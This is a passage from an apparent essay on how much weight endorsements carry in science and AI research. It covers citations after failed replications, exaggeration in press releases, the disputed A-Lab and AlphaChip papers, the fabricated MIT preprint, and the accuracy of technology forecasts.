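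The sample of 24 is small, and the researchers didn't compare it with less-cited trials, so the 83% doesn't give a likelihood ratio. Most of the studies were randomised trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and their design may explain the good result as much as their fame does. Some of the later meta-analyses also included the original trial, which makes agreement more likely. The result does rule out the general claim that famous papers are usually wrong.

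### Citations after a failed replication

Citation counts may not become more informative with time, because researchers often keep citing findings that failed to replicate. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that the citation gap between these findings and those that replicated did not narrow significantly after the replication results came out. They also read about 2,000 later papers that cited the failed findings, and only 12% acknowledged the failure.

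Clark and colleagues found some correction in a larger sample of 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate. They compared each paper's citations before and after the failure, adjusting for the usual rise and fall as a paper ages. Citations dropped by an average of 14%, from about 24 a year to 21, and the drop grew over time. Other criticism of the same papers may have contributed.

A reader looking at a paper's citation count would never notice a drop of that size, because the total keeps rising. A famous paper can gain hundreds of citations after someone has refuted it. Reading a few of the citing papers isn't a reliable check either. If each has a 12% chance of mentioning the failure, someone who reads ten of them has a 28% chance of finding no mention of it. Searching for the finding's name plus "replication" is faster and works better.

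### How a difference of 153 became a ratio

The publicity for the citation study shows how a finding can change on its way to the public. Papers that failed to replicate had, on average, 153 more citations than papers that replicated, but the study words this badly, stating that papers that replicate "are cited 153 times less". UC San Diego's press release, *A New Replication Crisis*, announced that papers that can't be replicated are cited "153 times more", and gave a figure of "300 times more" for *Nature* and *Science*. The Swiss research magazine *Horizons* then reported in *Non-replicable work is gaining more citations* that failed papers were cited more than 150 times more often.

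The figure of 153 must be a difference in citations per paper, not a ratio. The 80 papers had about 20,000 citations in total, or roughly 250 each, and half had failed to replicate. A difference of 153 therefore means about 330 citations for a typical failed paper and 175 for a successful one, or about twice as many. If the ratio were 153, a typical failed paper would have had 153 times 175 citations, or about 27,000, which is more than all 80 papers combined.

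Times Higher Education's *Studies that fail to replicate 'get more citations'* correctly reported the yearly difference of 16 but misreported another figure. It said that failed papers in *Nature* and *Science* had 38 to 44 more citations a year than successful ones. In the original paper, 38 and 44 are the average yearly citations of articles in the two journals, which Serra-Garcia and Gneezy included for comparison.

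Gelman noticed the problem from the first sentence of the press release. He would have reported the result as a ratio of 1.5 or 2, whichever was right, and he suspects that 153 was used because it looked better. The error started with an ambiguous phrase in a peer-reviewed paper. The press office didn't catch it, even with the researchers' cooperation, and reporters who had no obvious reason to doubt it passed it on to readers. These outlets all endorsed the claim, apparently without doing the division to check it.

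Exaggeration in press releases is common. Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 releases about health research from 20 leading British universities with the original papers and the resulting news stories. About a third of the releases made a stronger claim about cause and effect than the paper did. Of the news stories based on those releases, 81% also exaggerated the causal claim, compared with 18% of stories based on the other releases.

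Those figures can't show that the releases caused the exaggeration, since press officers and reporters may both tend to exaggerate certain topics. Adams and colleagues (2019) tested this in a randomised trial with nine British press offices, editing some releases to match the strength of the evidence. Headlines followed the edited releases, but the difference was small when the researchers compared the groups as originally assigned. The careful releases got about as much coverage as the others, so press offices apparently gain little by exaggerating.

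When several news outlets repeat the same striking number, they may all have taken it from one press release, so their agreement counts as one endorsement. The quickest way to check the number is to look it up in the paper.

### Does attention bring more citations?

Papers in the news also tend to get more citations. Reporters might be good at picking important papers, or their stories might bring papers to researchers' notice. A 1978 strike at the *New York Times* let researchers separate the two explanations. For about 12 weeks, the newspaper's staff prepared an "edition of record" that never went on sale, so they still chose which medical papers to cover, but nobody read the stories.

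Phillips and colleagues (1991) compared *New England Journal of Medicine* articles that the *New York Times* had covered with similar articles it hadn't. In 1979, when the newspaper was on sale, the covered articles got about 73% more citations in the first year. During a twelve-week strike, when reporters still chose articles to cover but the newspaper wasn't sold, the chosen articles got no more citations than the others. If reporters were merely good at spotting papers that would become influential, their choices should have been cited more during the strike too. They chose only a few articles in those twelve weeks, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the pattern is hard to explain unless publicity itself had some effect.

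The venue may have a similar effect in AI. Researchers who work on language models can submit to conferences on language processing, such as ACL, or to general machine learning conferences, such as NeurIPS. *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026) matched each paper at a general conference with the three papers from language-processing venues in the same year that were most similar in content. The papers at general conferences had about 75% more citations.

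Differences between authors, including any difference in fame between those at the general conferences and the rest, don't explain the gap. When Jurgens compared papers by the same person, using 4,015 researchers who had published in both kinds of venue, the gap grew to 118%.

Differences between papers could still explain the gap. Someone with one excellent paper and one routine one may send the excellent one to NeurIPS, and comparing titles and abstracts won't reveal which is which. The language-processing group also includes main conferences, workshops and a secondary track called Findings, so part of the gap may reflect the difference between a main conference and a workshop. Jurgens writes of venues that "confer" a citation premium but also states, among the paper's limitations, that it makes no causal claim, which is the safer description. The 75% is an estimate of how much more attention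 similar-looking papers get, and the part caused by the venue could be a good deal smaller.

Whatever its cause, the citation gap between venues matters when a reader compares papers. Suppose a NeurIPS paper with 70 citations reports that language models can plan several steps ahead, and an ACL paper with 40 reports that they can't. We would expect that gap from the venues alone, so the counts give no reason to prefer the first paper.

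Newspapers favour prestigious journals, and press coverage seems to raise citations. A paper with a famous journal's name, a newspaper story and a long list of citations may therefore have three apparent endorsements that all result from one editor's decision.

### News about AI

As far as the published research shows, nobody has checked a large sample of AI news stories against later evidence, as Dumas-Mallet and colleagues did for medicine. But researchers have measured where the stories come from. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018), at the Reuters Institute, examined 760 articles about AI from six British news outlets. Nearly 60% were about an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources worked in industry, about twice as many as in universities.

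Those articles appeared years before chatbots became widely used, and the proportions may have changed. But if reporters still rely on companies this much, AI coverage has two weaknesses that are milder in medical coverage. The company making a claim often decides when it becomes news, and the people best placed to explain the claim may have a financial interest in it, so their praise adds little evidence.

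AI news also consists largely of first findings. Reporters cover a new model's abilities in the week of its release, and they have often moved on to the next model by the time outside researchers have tested those abilities properly. We can't use the medical figures to estimate what share of such claims hold up, because rerunning a benchmark is very different from repeating a study of depression. But corrections probably go unreported in AI too, because coverage of them depends on what makes news and not on the subject. Someone who remembers a headline about a model's performance should look up later tests of that model by name, rather than expect a newspaper to report that the result didn't hold up.

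## AI findings that had prestigious backing

Nobody has yet tested a large sample of AI claims to see which ones held up, so the direct evidence on endorsements in AI comes mostly from individual cases. The best-documented cases are disputed ones, which can show how an endorsement goes wrong but not how often, because nobody has checked the undisputed papers as thoroughly. *Nature* published the claims about A-Lab and AlphaChip, which were both later disputed, as were its papers on Microsoft's topological qubit. But it also published AlphaFold 2, one of AI's clearest successes.

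### A-Lab and its 41 materials

A-Lab is an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Software proposes recipes for inorganic compounds, robots mix and heat the powders, and other software identifies the products. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (*Nature*, November 2023) that the lab had made 41 novel compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted. *Nature* accepted the paper about five months after receiving it.

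On the same day, *Nature* published a paper in which Google DeepMind reported 2.2 million predicted crystal structures. The two papers overlapped, so they are not fully separate endorsements of AI-driven materials discovery. Berkeley Lab (2023) said in its press release that A-Lab's tests used some of DeepMind's calculations, and two DeepMind researchers co-wrote the A-Lab paper.

A-Lab identifies its products by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged, and its software compares this pattern with the one calculated for the target compound. Soon after publication, Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, wrote on X that the analysis had "very serious problems". According to Chemistry World (2024), Leslie Schoop of Princeton then contacted him and suggested they work on a fuller analysis together. They posted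 it as a preprint in January 2024, and the journal *PRX Energy* published it in March.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined 43 compounds, the original 41 plus two that the Berkeley team had made by reheating failed samples, and concluded that none was new.

Leeman and colleagues' main explanation is that A-Lab's predictions ignored disorder. In many known compounds, two metals share the same positions in the crystal roughly at random. Because this is hard to model, databases of predicted materials give each metal its own fixed position, which makes the ordered version look like a separate compound that nobody has made. When the lab produces the known, disordered compound, the software can misidentify it as the ordered one and record a success. Leeman and colleagues think this probably happened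 with two thirds of the claimed successes. They noticed similar problems in the small part of DeepMind's database they examined, so the two *Nature* papers may share a mistake.

Many of the other products looked more like mixtures of known compounds. A few were what A-Lab said they were, but other chemists had already reported them. Leeman and colleagues also criticised how the team tested its claims. A pattern that fits the target isn't enough, because it might fit known compounds just as well.

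Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project with Yan Zeng, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023. He provided more data to support the results and agreed that a human could analyse the samples better, but said the project aimed to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. Chemistry in Australia objected that a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature* also gives authority to the machine's conclusions. This seems right, because readers who saw "novel materials" in a *Nature* title would assume that chemists had confirmed the materials were novel.

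The reviewers may still have been right that the work was important. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist who wasn't involved, told Chemistry World that the approach deserved high-level publication, even though the software had mistaken variants of one compound for several new ones.

*Nature* published a correction on 19 January 2026, almost 26 months after the original paper. For *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the diffraction patterns by hand, and outside reviewers checked the new analysis. The re-analysis confirmed 36 of the 40 successes and left four inconclusive. The team also removed one compound that had been in the software's training data by mistake.

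| | As published in 2023 | As corrected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| End of the title | "novel materials" | "inorganic materials" |
| Compounds made | 41 of 58 | 36 of 57 |
| Success rate | 71% | 63% |
| Recipes that produced their target | 37% of 355 | 30% of 353 |

The team now says that "novel" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The original text only partly supports this. It defined the targets as new to the lab, but the same sentence added that, as far as the team knew, no one had previously reported synthesizing 52 of the 58. The corrected sentence leaves out the claim about those 52 targets.

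In the corrected article, now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, a synthesis counts as successful if it produces either an ordered or a partially disordered version of the target. A disordered compound that chemists already knew can therefore count as a success, so the correction does not confirm 36 new materials. The figure of 36 counts the times the lab made roughly what it was trying to make, whereas the critics were counting materials new to science and found none.

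The two sides still disagree about what some of the powders contain. The Berkeley team says that none of the 36 patterns can be fitted satisfactorily without the target compound, whereas Leeman and colleagues found that known compounds explained many of them better. Dairaghi reports in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* that the Berkeley team has since published a method that passes ambiguous results to a human expert.

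### A preprint with famous admirers

Unlike the A-Lab paper, which journal reviewers had examined, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* became famous before any journal had accepted it. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a PhD student in economics at MIT, posted it as a preprint in November 2024. It described the introduction of an AI tool at a company with more than 1,000 researchers. The paper reported that teams using AI produced 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high profile AI productivity study used data that cannot* (2025).

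According to Futurism, the *Wall Street Journal*, *Nature* and *The Atlantic* covered Toner-Rodgers's paper, and two leading MIT economists, David Autor and Daron Acemoglu, praised it. Acemoglu, who had just won a Nobel prize, called it "fantastic". Toner-Rodgers had also submitted the paper to the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, but that is not an endorsement, because anyone can submit a paper there.

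In January 2025, a computer scientist with experience in materials science took concerns about the paper to Acemoglu and Autor, according to TechCrunch's *MIT disavows doctoral student paper on AI's productivity benefits*. They alerted MIT, which began a confidential review in early February. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record*, published on 16 May 2025, said the university had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT had asked the preprint server arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn and had contacted the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. Acemoglu and Autor added that nobody should rely on the findings in academic or public discussions.

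MIT said student privacy laws and its own policy prevented it from disclosing the outcome of the review, so its statement doesn't explain what was wrong with the data. The Wall Street Journal's *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* reported that Toner-Rodgers appeared to have invented the entire study.

Acemoglu and Autor are well qualified to judge whether an economic question matters and whether a study's design could answer it. But they couldn't tell from reading a manuscript whether a company really supplied the data. Well-invented data would impress a reader about as much as real data, so their praise was almost no evidence that the data was real (a likelihood ratio close to 1). The *Wall Street Journal* describes an academic culture at MIT that took integrity for granted. Professors there have since discussed examining the raw data behind students' papers, which would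 make their praise better evidence.

The number of endorsements could also mislead. Suppose a reader gave the paper's main claim a 20% chance and treated the three publications and two economists as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. That would multiply the odds by 32 and raise the reader's confidence to 89%. But all five endorsers were reacting to the same manuscript, and nothing suggests that any of them had contacted the company. If the last four endorsements added no evidence to the first, the reader's confidence should have risen only to 33%, and even that would be too high if the first endorser couldn't have detected a problem with the data.

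A writer for the Good Science Project, who had no access to the data, publicly criticised the paper several months before MIT's statement. He says that this took nothing special. He read the whole paper, including the appendices, and considered whether the story was plausible. He asked whether a first-year student could have found the time to classify 3,000 sets of lab notes by hand, in several unfamiliar technical fields, and whether any economist, even a famous one with a large team, had ever done this much fieldwork and coding alone in a year.

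An outsider could ask these questions in an afternoon. They couldn't prove that anything was wrong, but they were more relevant to whether the study had happened than another expert's opinion of its findings.

The confidential review may have protected the student's rights, but it left the public uninformed for about three months. During that time, in March 2025, the Congressional Research Service published a report on how generative AI was changing work. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists that report among its sources on the case, which suggests the paper had reached the people who brief Congress.

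### AlphaChip and its first reviewers

The dispute over AlphaChip is harder to judge, because the method works well enough for Google to use it and the disagreement is about whether it beats the alternatives. Chip designers have to decide where to put large blocks, such as memory arrays, among many smaller components. Poor placement makes the wires longer, which can waste power and slow the chip down.

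In June 2021 a team at Google reported in *Nature* that an AI system could place a chip's blocks in under six hours and match or beat human experts on all key measures. The system, later named AlphaChip, learns by trial and error. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, it starts with a blank grid, places one component at a time and receives a score for the finished layout. It practises on older chip designs before attempting a new one.

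Andrew Kahng of the University of California, San Diego, a leading specialist in chip layout, wrote an admiring commentary that *Nature* published alongside the paper. He had also been one of the paper's reviewers, so *Nature*'s decision to publish it was partly based on his opinion too.

Kahng then tried to reproduce the results. His team had to reverse-engineer parts of the method, and reported in early 2023 that human experts typically beat it. On 20 September *Nature* attached a note to the Google paper warning that people had questioned its performance claims. The journal withdrew Kahng's commentary the next day because he had changed his assessment, as Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* reported. Readers who had counted his review and his commentary as two endorsements had to discount both. By then other researchers had cited the Google paper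 well over 100 times.

The doubts had begun inside Google. *The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023) describes a second Google team that compared the AI system with simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s. Annealing makes many small changes to a layout and keeps most of those that help, but also some that don't, to avoid getting stuck. The second team concluded that a well-tuned version of annealing did better than the AI system. Google declined to publish the study and fired the researcher who had alleged fraud, and he sued.

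Markov, himself a specialist in chip layout, also lists gaps in the *Nature* paper:

- The main results covered only five blocks, all from Google's own AI chips, which it calls TPUs, and none from the public test designs that the field normally uses.
- The "six hours" left out the time the system had spent practising on 20 other blocks.
- The paper didn't describe the experience of the human designers or how much effort they had put in.

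A careful reader without specialist knowledge could have noticed most of these gaps in 2021.

### Google's reply

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, three of the *Nature* paper's authors, argue in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Kahng's team never tested their method. The system improves with pre-training, and Kahng's team did none. In Google's experiments on one public design, a version without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach the result a pre-trained version reached in six. They also say Kahng's team collected experience with 26 programs rather than Google's 512, used half as many graphics processors, stopped training too early, and tested the system on older types of chip.

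Goldie and colleagues also answer the accusations about conduct. They report that the researcher who alleged fraud told a Google investigator he had no evidence for it. An independent committee at Google reviewed the second team's paper and decided that its experiments didn't support its conclusions. Another Google team had reproduced the *Nature* results before the company released the code.

*Nature* finished its investigation in April 2024. Goldie and colleagues quote its conclusion that there was "little that actually needs correcting". In September the journal removed its warning and published an addendum by the Google team. Markov wrote in an updated critique that "none of the major concerns about the Nature paper have been addressed", according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*. That critique also appeared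 in a peer-reviewed journal, so both sides could now point to peer review.

Both sides also have interests in the outcome. Goldie and colleagues are defending their own work. Kahng was the senior author of RePlAce, one of the programs the Google team claimed to have beaten. Markov works for Synopsys, a company that sells chip design software, and Kahng supervised his doctoral thesis. Goldie and colleagues say Markov co-wrote the second Google team's study and didn't disclose this in his critique. They also accuse him of hiding his job at Synopsys, but an April 2024 version of the critique states it.

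Google's second team, Kahng's group and Markov aren't independent critics either, because they share people, methods and a background in conventional chip design. If specialists of this kind tend to underestimate machine learning, all three would make the same mistake. The fairness of their tests matters more than their independence.

### The test with Google's own trained model

In August 2024 Google released a version of AlphaChip that had already practised, which made a better test possible. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, have since revised their study to use it. They also increased the number of experience-collecting programs to 256, allowed twice the recommended amount of training and added more modern chip designs. Their main comparison covers three designs, each in three manufacturing technologies:

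| AlphaChip compared with | Measure | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | Total wire length | Annealing in 7 of 9 cases |
| Simulated annealing | The score AlphaChip learns to improve | Annealing in 6 of 9 cases |
| Simulated annealing | Signals arriving on time | AlphaChip in 6 of 9 cases |
| Human experts | Overall quality of larger designs | Humans in 5 of 6 cases |

AlphaChip also used far more computing power. On one design it needed about 21,500 processor-hours, some 24 times as many as annealing.

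These results address most of Google's objections to the first test and mostly support the critics. Cheng and colleagues ran AlphaChip on the one design that Google has made public and scored better than Google's own reference run, so they had probably set the software up correctly. Annealing still beat AlphaChip on that design.

However, AlphaChip did better than annealing on timing, which affects how fast a chip can run. The test was also limited because Cheng and colleagues couldn't recreate Google's training, which uses blocks from earlier generations of the same chips. The version they trained on variants of a single design scored worse than the model Google had released. AlphaChip may therefore do better on Google's chips than on anyone else's.

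Outsiders can't repeat the comparison with human designers that made the *Nature* paper famous, because Google hasn't released the TPU blocks. According to Cheng and colleagues, neither the paper's data nor its code was fully available as of November 2025, and outsiders could run but not inspect two important parts of the software. Goldie and colleagues maintain that the published code allows full reproduction of their methods. Even if it does, outsiders would still need the TPU blocks to repeat the comparison.

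### Use as an endorsement

Google's strongest evidence for AlphaChip is that it uses the method's layouts in its own chips. Goldie and colleagues report 10 of these layouts in one TPU generation, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after, plus seven in a general-purpose processor. MediaTek, a large chip designer, says it has extended the method for its own chips.

Google's use of the layouts in its TPUs is stronger evidence than a citation or a commentary, because a bad layout would cost Google money. If Yudkowsky is right about incentives, this kind of endorsement should be reliable. Markov suggests that Google might use inferior layouts to support its own research. Goldie and colleagues reply that TPUs are a multibillion-dollar project and that the chip team took a long time to trust the system. Their reply seems much more plausible.

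Using a layout in a chip shows only that the layout was good enough. Google also reports that AlphaChip's layouts have shorter wires than its human designers' layouts, which is evidence for part of the original claim. Neither fact shows that annealing or a commercial program would have done worse. Google compared AlphaChip with two leading commercial programs in a blind internal test in May 2020, and says AlphaChip won 13 to 4 against one and 15 to 1 against the other, with a few ties. That result would be the most useful evidence here, but nobody outside Google can check it because licensing agreements generally prohibit publishing such comparisons.

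I think readers can be fairly confident that AlphaChip produces usable layouts, but should doubt that it beats the best conventional methods on chips in general. The paper's acceptance by *Nature* shouldn't change either view much, now that direct tests and years of use are available as evidence. An open contest on public designs, with each team running its own software, would help more than another expert's opinion.

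### A contest with hidden answers

Since 1994, biologists have held a contest called CASP to test predictions of protein shapes. Proteins are chains of small molecules that fold into complicated shapes, and researchers had tried for decades to predict the shape from the sequence of the chain. Every two years, the organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published. They give the teams only the sequences, then compare the predictions with the measured shapes.

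DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in the 2020 contest. Its typical error in placing a protein's backbone was about 1 angstrom, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 angstroms for the next best method. The organisers announced the results at the end of November 2020, and *Nature* published DeepMind's paper the following July.

*Nature*'s approval added little to the case that DeepMind's predictions were accurate, because readers could already see the contest results. The reviewers could still help by checking that DeepMind had described the method properly.

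The contest's design ruled out several problems that critics raised about AlphaChip. DeepMind couldn't choose proteins that suited its system or adjust the system after seeing the answers. It also couldn't make rival methods look weak by running them badly, because the rivals ran their own. For the AlphaChip paper, Google chose the blocks, ran the competing software and kept the designs private. It may have done this fairly, but readers had to take that on trust.

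CASP tests how accurately a system predicts protein shapes. AlphaFold 2's success there is strong evidence that it can predict the shapes of many proteins, but much weaker evidence that it will lead to new medicines sooner, since finding a protein's shape is only one step in developing a drug.

The Berkeley team could have run a small blind test by sending outside chemists some of A-Lab's powders, along with a few known compounds, and asking them to identify every sample without knowing the targets. If the chemists had kept finding known compounds where the software reported new ones, the team would have learned about the problem before publication.

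### Proofs that others can check

A mathematical proof can be checked without a contest, because the proof itself contains the evidence. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on the affected work.

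As of 8 October the count was three out of 722, or 0.4%. Two days is far too short for mathematicians to read hundreds of research papers, so this figure isn't an error rate. A single wrong sign invalidated all three manuscripts, and an error in a result that many others relied on could invalidate dozens. A human mathematician's mistake in a widely used lemma could do the same, but 722 manuscripts from one source are more likely to share a weakness than 722 from different authors.

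Computer checking prevents this sort of error, because a wrong sign that affected the proof would make the check fail. On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions.

A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. Once a computer has checked every step, expert agreement that the steps are correct adds almost no evidence. Expert approval is useful evidence that the formal statement captures the question people had been asking, which a computer can't check. The computer can verify a flawless proof of a weaker claim than the one in the headline, so someone who knows the subject has to read the statement and its definitions.

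In the committee's report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues also criticised OpenAI for not properly crediting the earlier human work that the proof rests on. The omission doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, but it matters when judging what the result shows about AI, because completing a long human effort is different from starting from scratch. Existence is also only half of the Yang–Mills problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The other half, the mass gap, was still open in late November.

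### How long corrections took

The disputed claims took very different lengths of time to get a formal response:

| Claim | Made public | Formal response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip | June 2021 | *Nature*'s warning, September 2023 | 27 months |
| AlphaChip | June 2021 | Addendum, September 2024 | 39 months |
| A-Lab | November 2023 | Correction, January 2026 | 26 months |
| Toner-Rodgers preprint | November 2024 | MIT's statement, May 2025 | 6 months |
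| Three OpenAI manuscripts | 6 October 2026 | Withdrawal, 7 October 2026 | 1 day |

Correcting the A-Lab paper was harder than withdrawing OpenAI's manuscripts, so the two cases don't show that *Nature* is careless and OpenAI careful. A sign error is easy to confirm once someone has spotted it, and OpenAI could withdraw its own manuscripts without asking anyone. For the A-Lab correction, people had to re-analyse dozens of diffraction patterns, and outside reviewers had to check the work. *Nature* also had to be fair to authors who disputed the criticism.

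Still, because corrections are delayed, the lack of one is weak evidence that a recent paper is sound. In the summer of 2024, the A-Lab article in *Nature* still had its original title and all 41 compounds, although *PRX Energy* had published the critique months earlier.

The first public criticism often appeared in places with little prestige. Palgrave raised his objections on X, and Kahng's team reported its first AlphaChip tests in an invited conference paper that hadn't been peer reviewed. Goldie and colleagues mention the lack of peer review prominently in their reply, but the objections that matter are the specific ones about practice and computing power. Plenty of criticism on social media is presumably wrong, and nobody seems to have counted how often it turns out to be right. Readers should therefore judge a specific objection by whether it identifies something others can check,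 such as a diffraction pattern that fits a known compound, and then see whether the authors have answered it.

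## What past technology hype shows

Most AI claims are too recent for anyone to know how they will turn out, but many older technologies have had decades to succeed or fail. Sceptics about AI often cite cold fusion, which didn't work, while enthusiasts cite space rockets, which the *New York Times* once said couldn't work. Both sides could easily find more examples, so these don't show how often hype is right. To find that out, several researchers have taken a whole set of past predictions and checked every one.

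### The hype cycle

The best-known model of technology hype is the hype cycle, which the consulting firm Gartner sells to companies deciding when to invest. It has five phases. A possible breakthrough attracts publicity, often before there is a usable product. Early success stories then raise expectations to a peak, though many projects fail. Interest drops into a "trough of disillusionment", and some producers go out of business. If the survivors improve their products, more companies find uses for them. In the last phase, adoption becomes widespread.

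If most technologies followed this path, readers could use press coverage to help predict timing. They could expect a slump after a burst of excitement, and success after the slump.

The evidence that technologies follow Gartner's hype cycle is poor. In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) examined 46 energy technologies in Gartner's reports from 2003 to 2009. They compared three of them, including solar and tidal power, with counts of news articles and web searches. They strongly criticised the method and urged Gartner to give the curve a mathematical basis. Without one, "expectations" has no unit, and it is hard to show that Gartner has misplaced a technology on the curve. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own databases and found results that didn't match its reports.

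Michael Mullany of Icon Ventures, a venture capital firm, reviewed 20 years of Gartner's hype cycle charts and concluded that their predictions had held up "not that well." He counted more than 200 technologies. Over 50 appeared in only one year, and only a handful, such as cloud computing and 3D printing, moved along the chart roughly as predicted.

*The Economist* estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement to despondency to wide adoption, and that six in ten of those that enter the trough of despondency never come out. If both estimates describe the same technologies, about half of them enter the trough, with 20% of the total recovering and 30% not. The other half never enter it, and many of those still come into wide use. The cycle probably feels familiar because people remember the survivors. Railways and the internet both had a bubble, a crash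 and then lasting success, and few people can name the technologies that crashed for good.

404 Media's *Generative AI Hype Cycle Is Hitting Trough of Disillusionment* quotes a June 2024 Gartner report that placed generative AI past the peak of the hype cycle. Models have improved enormously since then, and far more people use them. Gartner's chart describes expectations, so this progress doesn't refute it, and many companies may well have been disappointed that summer. But the placement was useless for predicting what the models would soon be able to do.

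### How accurate published forecasts were

Forecasts are easier to score than a hype curve. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) checked many kinds of technology forecasts in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, reports how a panel rated 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, scored 81 forecasts for 2020 from sources that included a think-tank report and a novel. They also describe a 1981 forecasting exercise on mental health care that Parente and Anderson-Parente checked 30 years later.

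Shekelle and Goldman had specialists judge predictions that other experts made in 2001 about Alzheimer's and heart disease (*Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations*, 2018). Funk looked up the sales of 40 "breakthrough technologies" that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* picked between 2001 and 2005 (*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, 2017).

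| Study | Years ahead | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | 1 to 10 | Happened close to the predicted date | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 or more | Happened close to the predicted date | 14% |
| Albright | Up to 33 | Panel judged it good and timely | Under 50% |
| Kott and Perconti | 20 to 30 | Working system existed somewhere by 2020 | 76% (average score) |
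| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 30 | Happened, or didn't, as predicted | 72% of 18 |
| Shekelle and Goldman | 16 | Close, or right in direction | 88% of 17 |
| Funk | 10 to 14 | Sales above $10 billion | 10% of 40 |

The rates run from 10% to 88%, and the different standards probably explain much of the range. Fye and colleagues allowed an error of 30% of the time horizon, so an event forecast for 20 years ahead could come up to six years early or late. Kott and Perconti set no such window and required only that a system exist by 2020, in any country, as a tested prototype, a product on sale or equipment in trial use. One of the 81 forecasts they assessed was that tanks would fire laser-guided munitions. Soviet tanks could already fire laser-guided missiles in the 1980s, so the forecast already met this standard when it was made.

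A high score therefore means little unless we know how hard the forecasts were. The mental health exercise is the only one in the table with an obvious baseline, because half of its 18 scenarios were supposed to happen and half weren't. Someone tossing a coin would get 13 or more right about 5% of the time, so the forecasters probably had some skill. Kahn and Wiener called the innovations they listed very likely, so a success rate below half is a sign of serious overconfidence.

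Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* names four of these studies and finds that they all share many limitations. Vagueness is a common problem. According to Cold Takes, most of the old predictions that the research firm Arb collected from the science fiction writers Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein had no clear date. For these, Arb generally used the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions.

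Although their methods differed, all three studies that compared fields found that forecasts about computing did better than others. Albright's panel judged about 80% of the computing and communication forecasts correct, and less than half in every other field. The military forecasts averaged 0.87 for information technologies, such as sensors and electronic warfare, and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Albright suggests that forecasters could extend an existing trend, because computers were already getting steadily cheaper and better in 1967. This is mildly encouraging for AI forecasts that extend a measured trend, but less so for those that depend on an idea nobody has had yet.

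Who published a forecast seems to matter little to its accuracy. Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of forecasts, and only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts from government documents did about as well as the rest. Expert judgement produced the most forecasts that eventually came true, while quantitative methods were better at predicting when. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early, but this may understate how often they were too early, because events that still haven't happened have no date to compare.

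### A magazine's list of breakthroughs

*Technology Review*'s list is itself an endorsement, since its editors chose the technologies after consulting leading experts. Of the 40 picks, only data mining, smart grids, biometrics and distributed storage had passed $10 billion in annual sales, mostly by 2015. Funk found eight other technologies that had passed the same mark without making the list, including smartphones, cloud computing and social networking. He blames an academic view of innovation, in which new products come from new science. Many of the picks, such as "glycomics" and "metabolomics", do sound more like research fields than products.

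A list whose picks mostly fail can still be useful evidence if they succeed more often than average. The editors picked 4 of the 12 big successes that Funk identified, or 33%. They also picked 29 technologies that he could measure and that stayed below $10 billion. Suppose, for illustration, that 300 technologies at the time were plausible candidates and never became that big. The editors would then have picked about 10% of the failures, and a place on the list would have a likelihood ratio of about 3.4. It would raise a technology's chance of big success from 4% to 12%. Nobody knows the real number of candidates, and Funk's list of missed successes is incomplete, so the true ratio could be much lower.

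How well the magazine's picks hold up also depends on when they are judged. Natural language processing, a 2001 pick, had a market of only $1 billion to $5 billion in Funk's data, and he excluded "universal translation", a 2004 pick, as too vague. Language models have since made both part of everyday life. Funk argues that a forecast is of little use to most people if it takes more than 10 or 15 years to come true. That standard is fair for an investor, but not for someone who wants to know whether a claim was right.

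### Four claims with different backing

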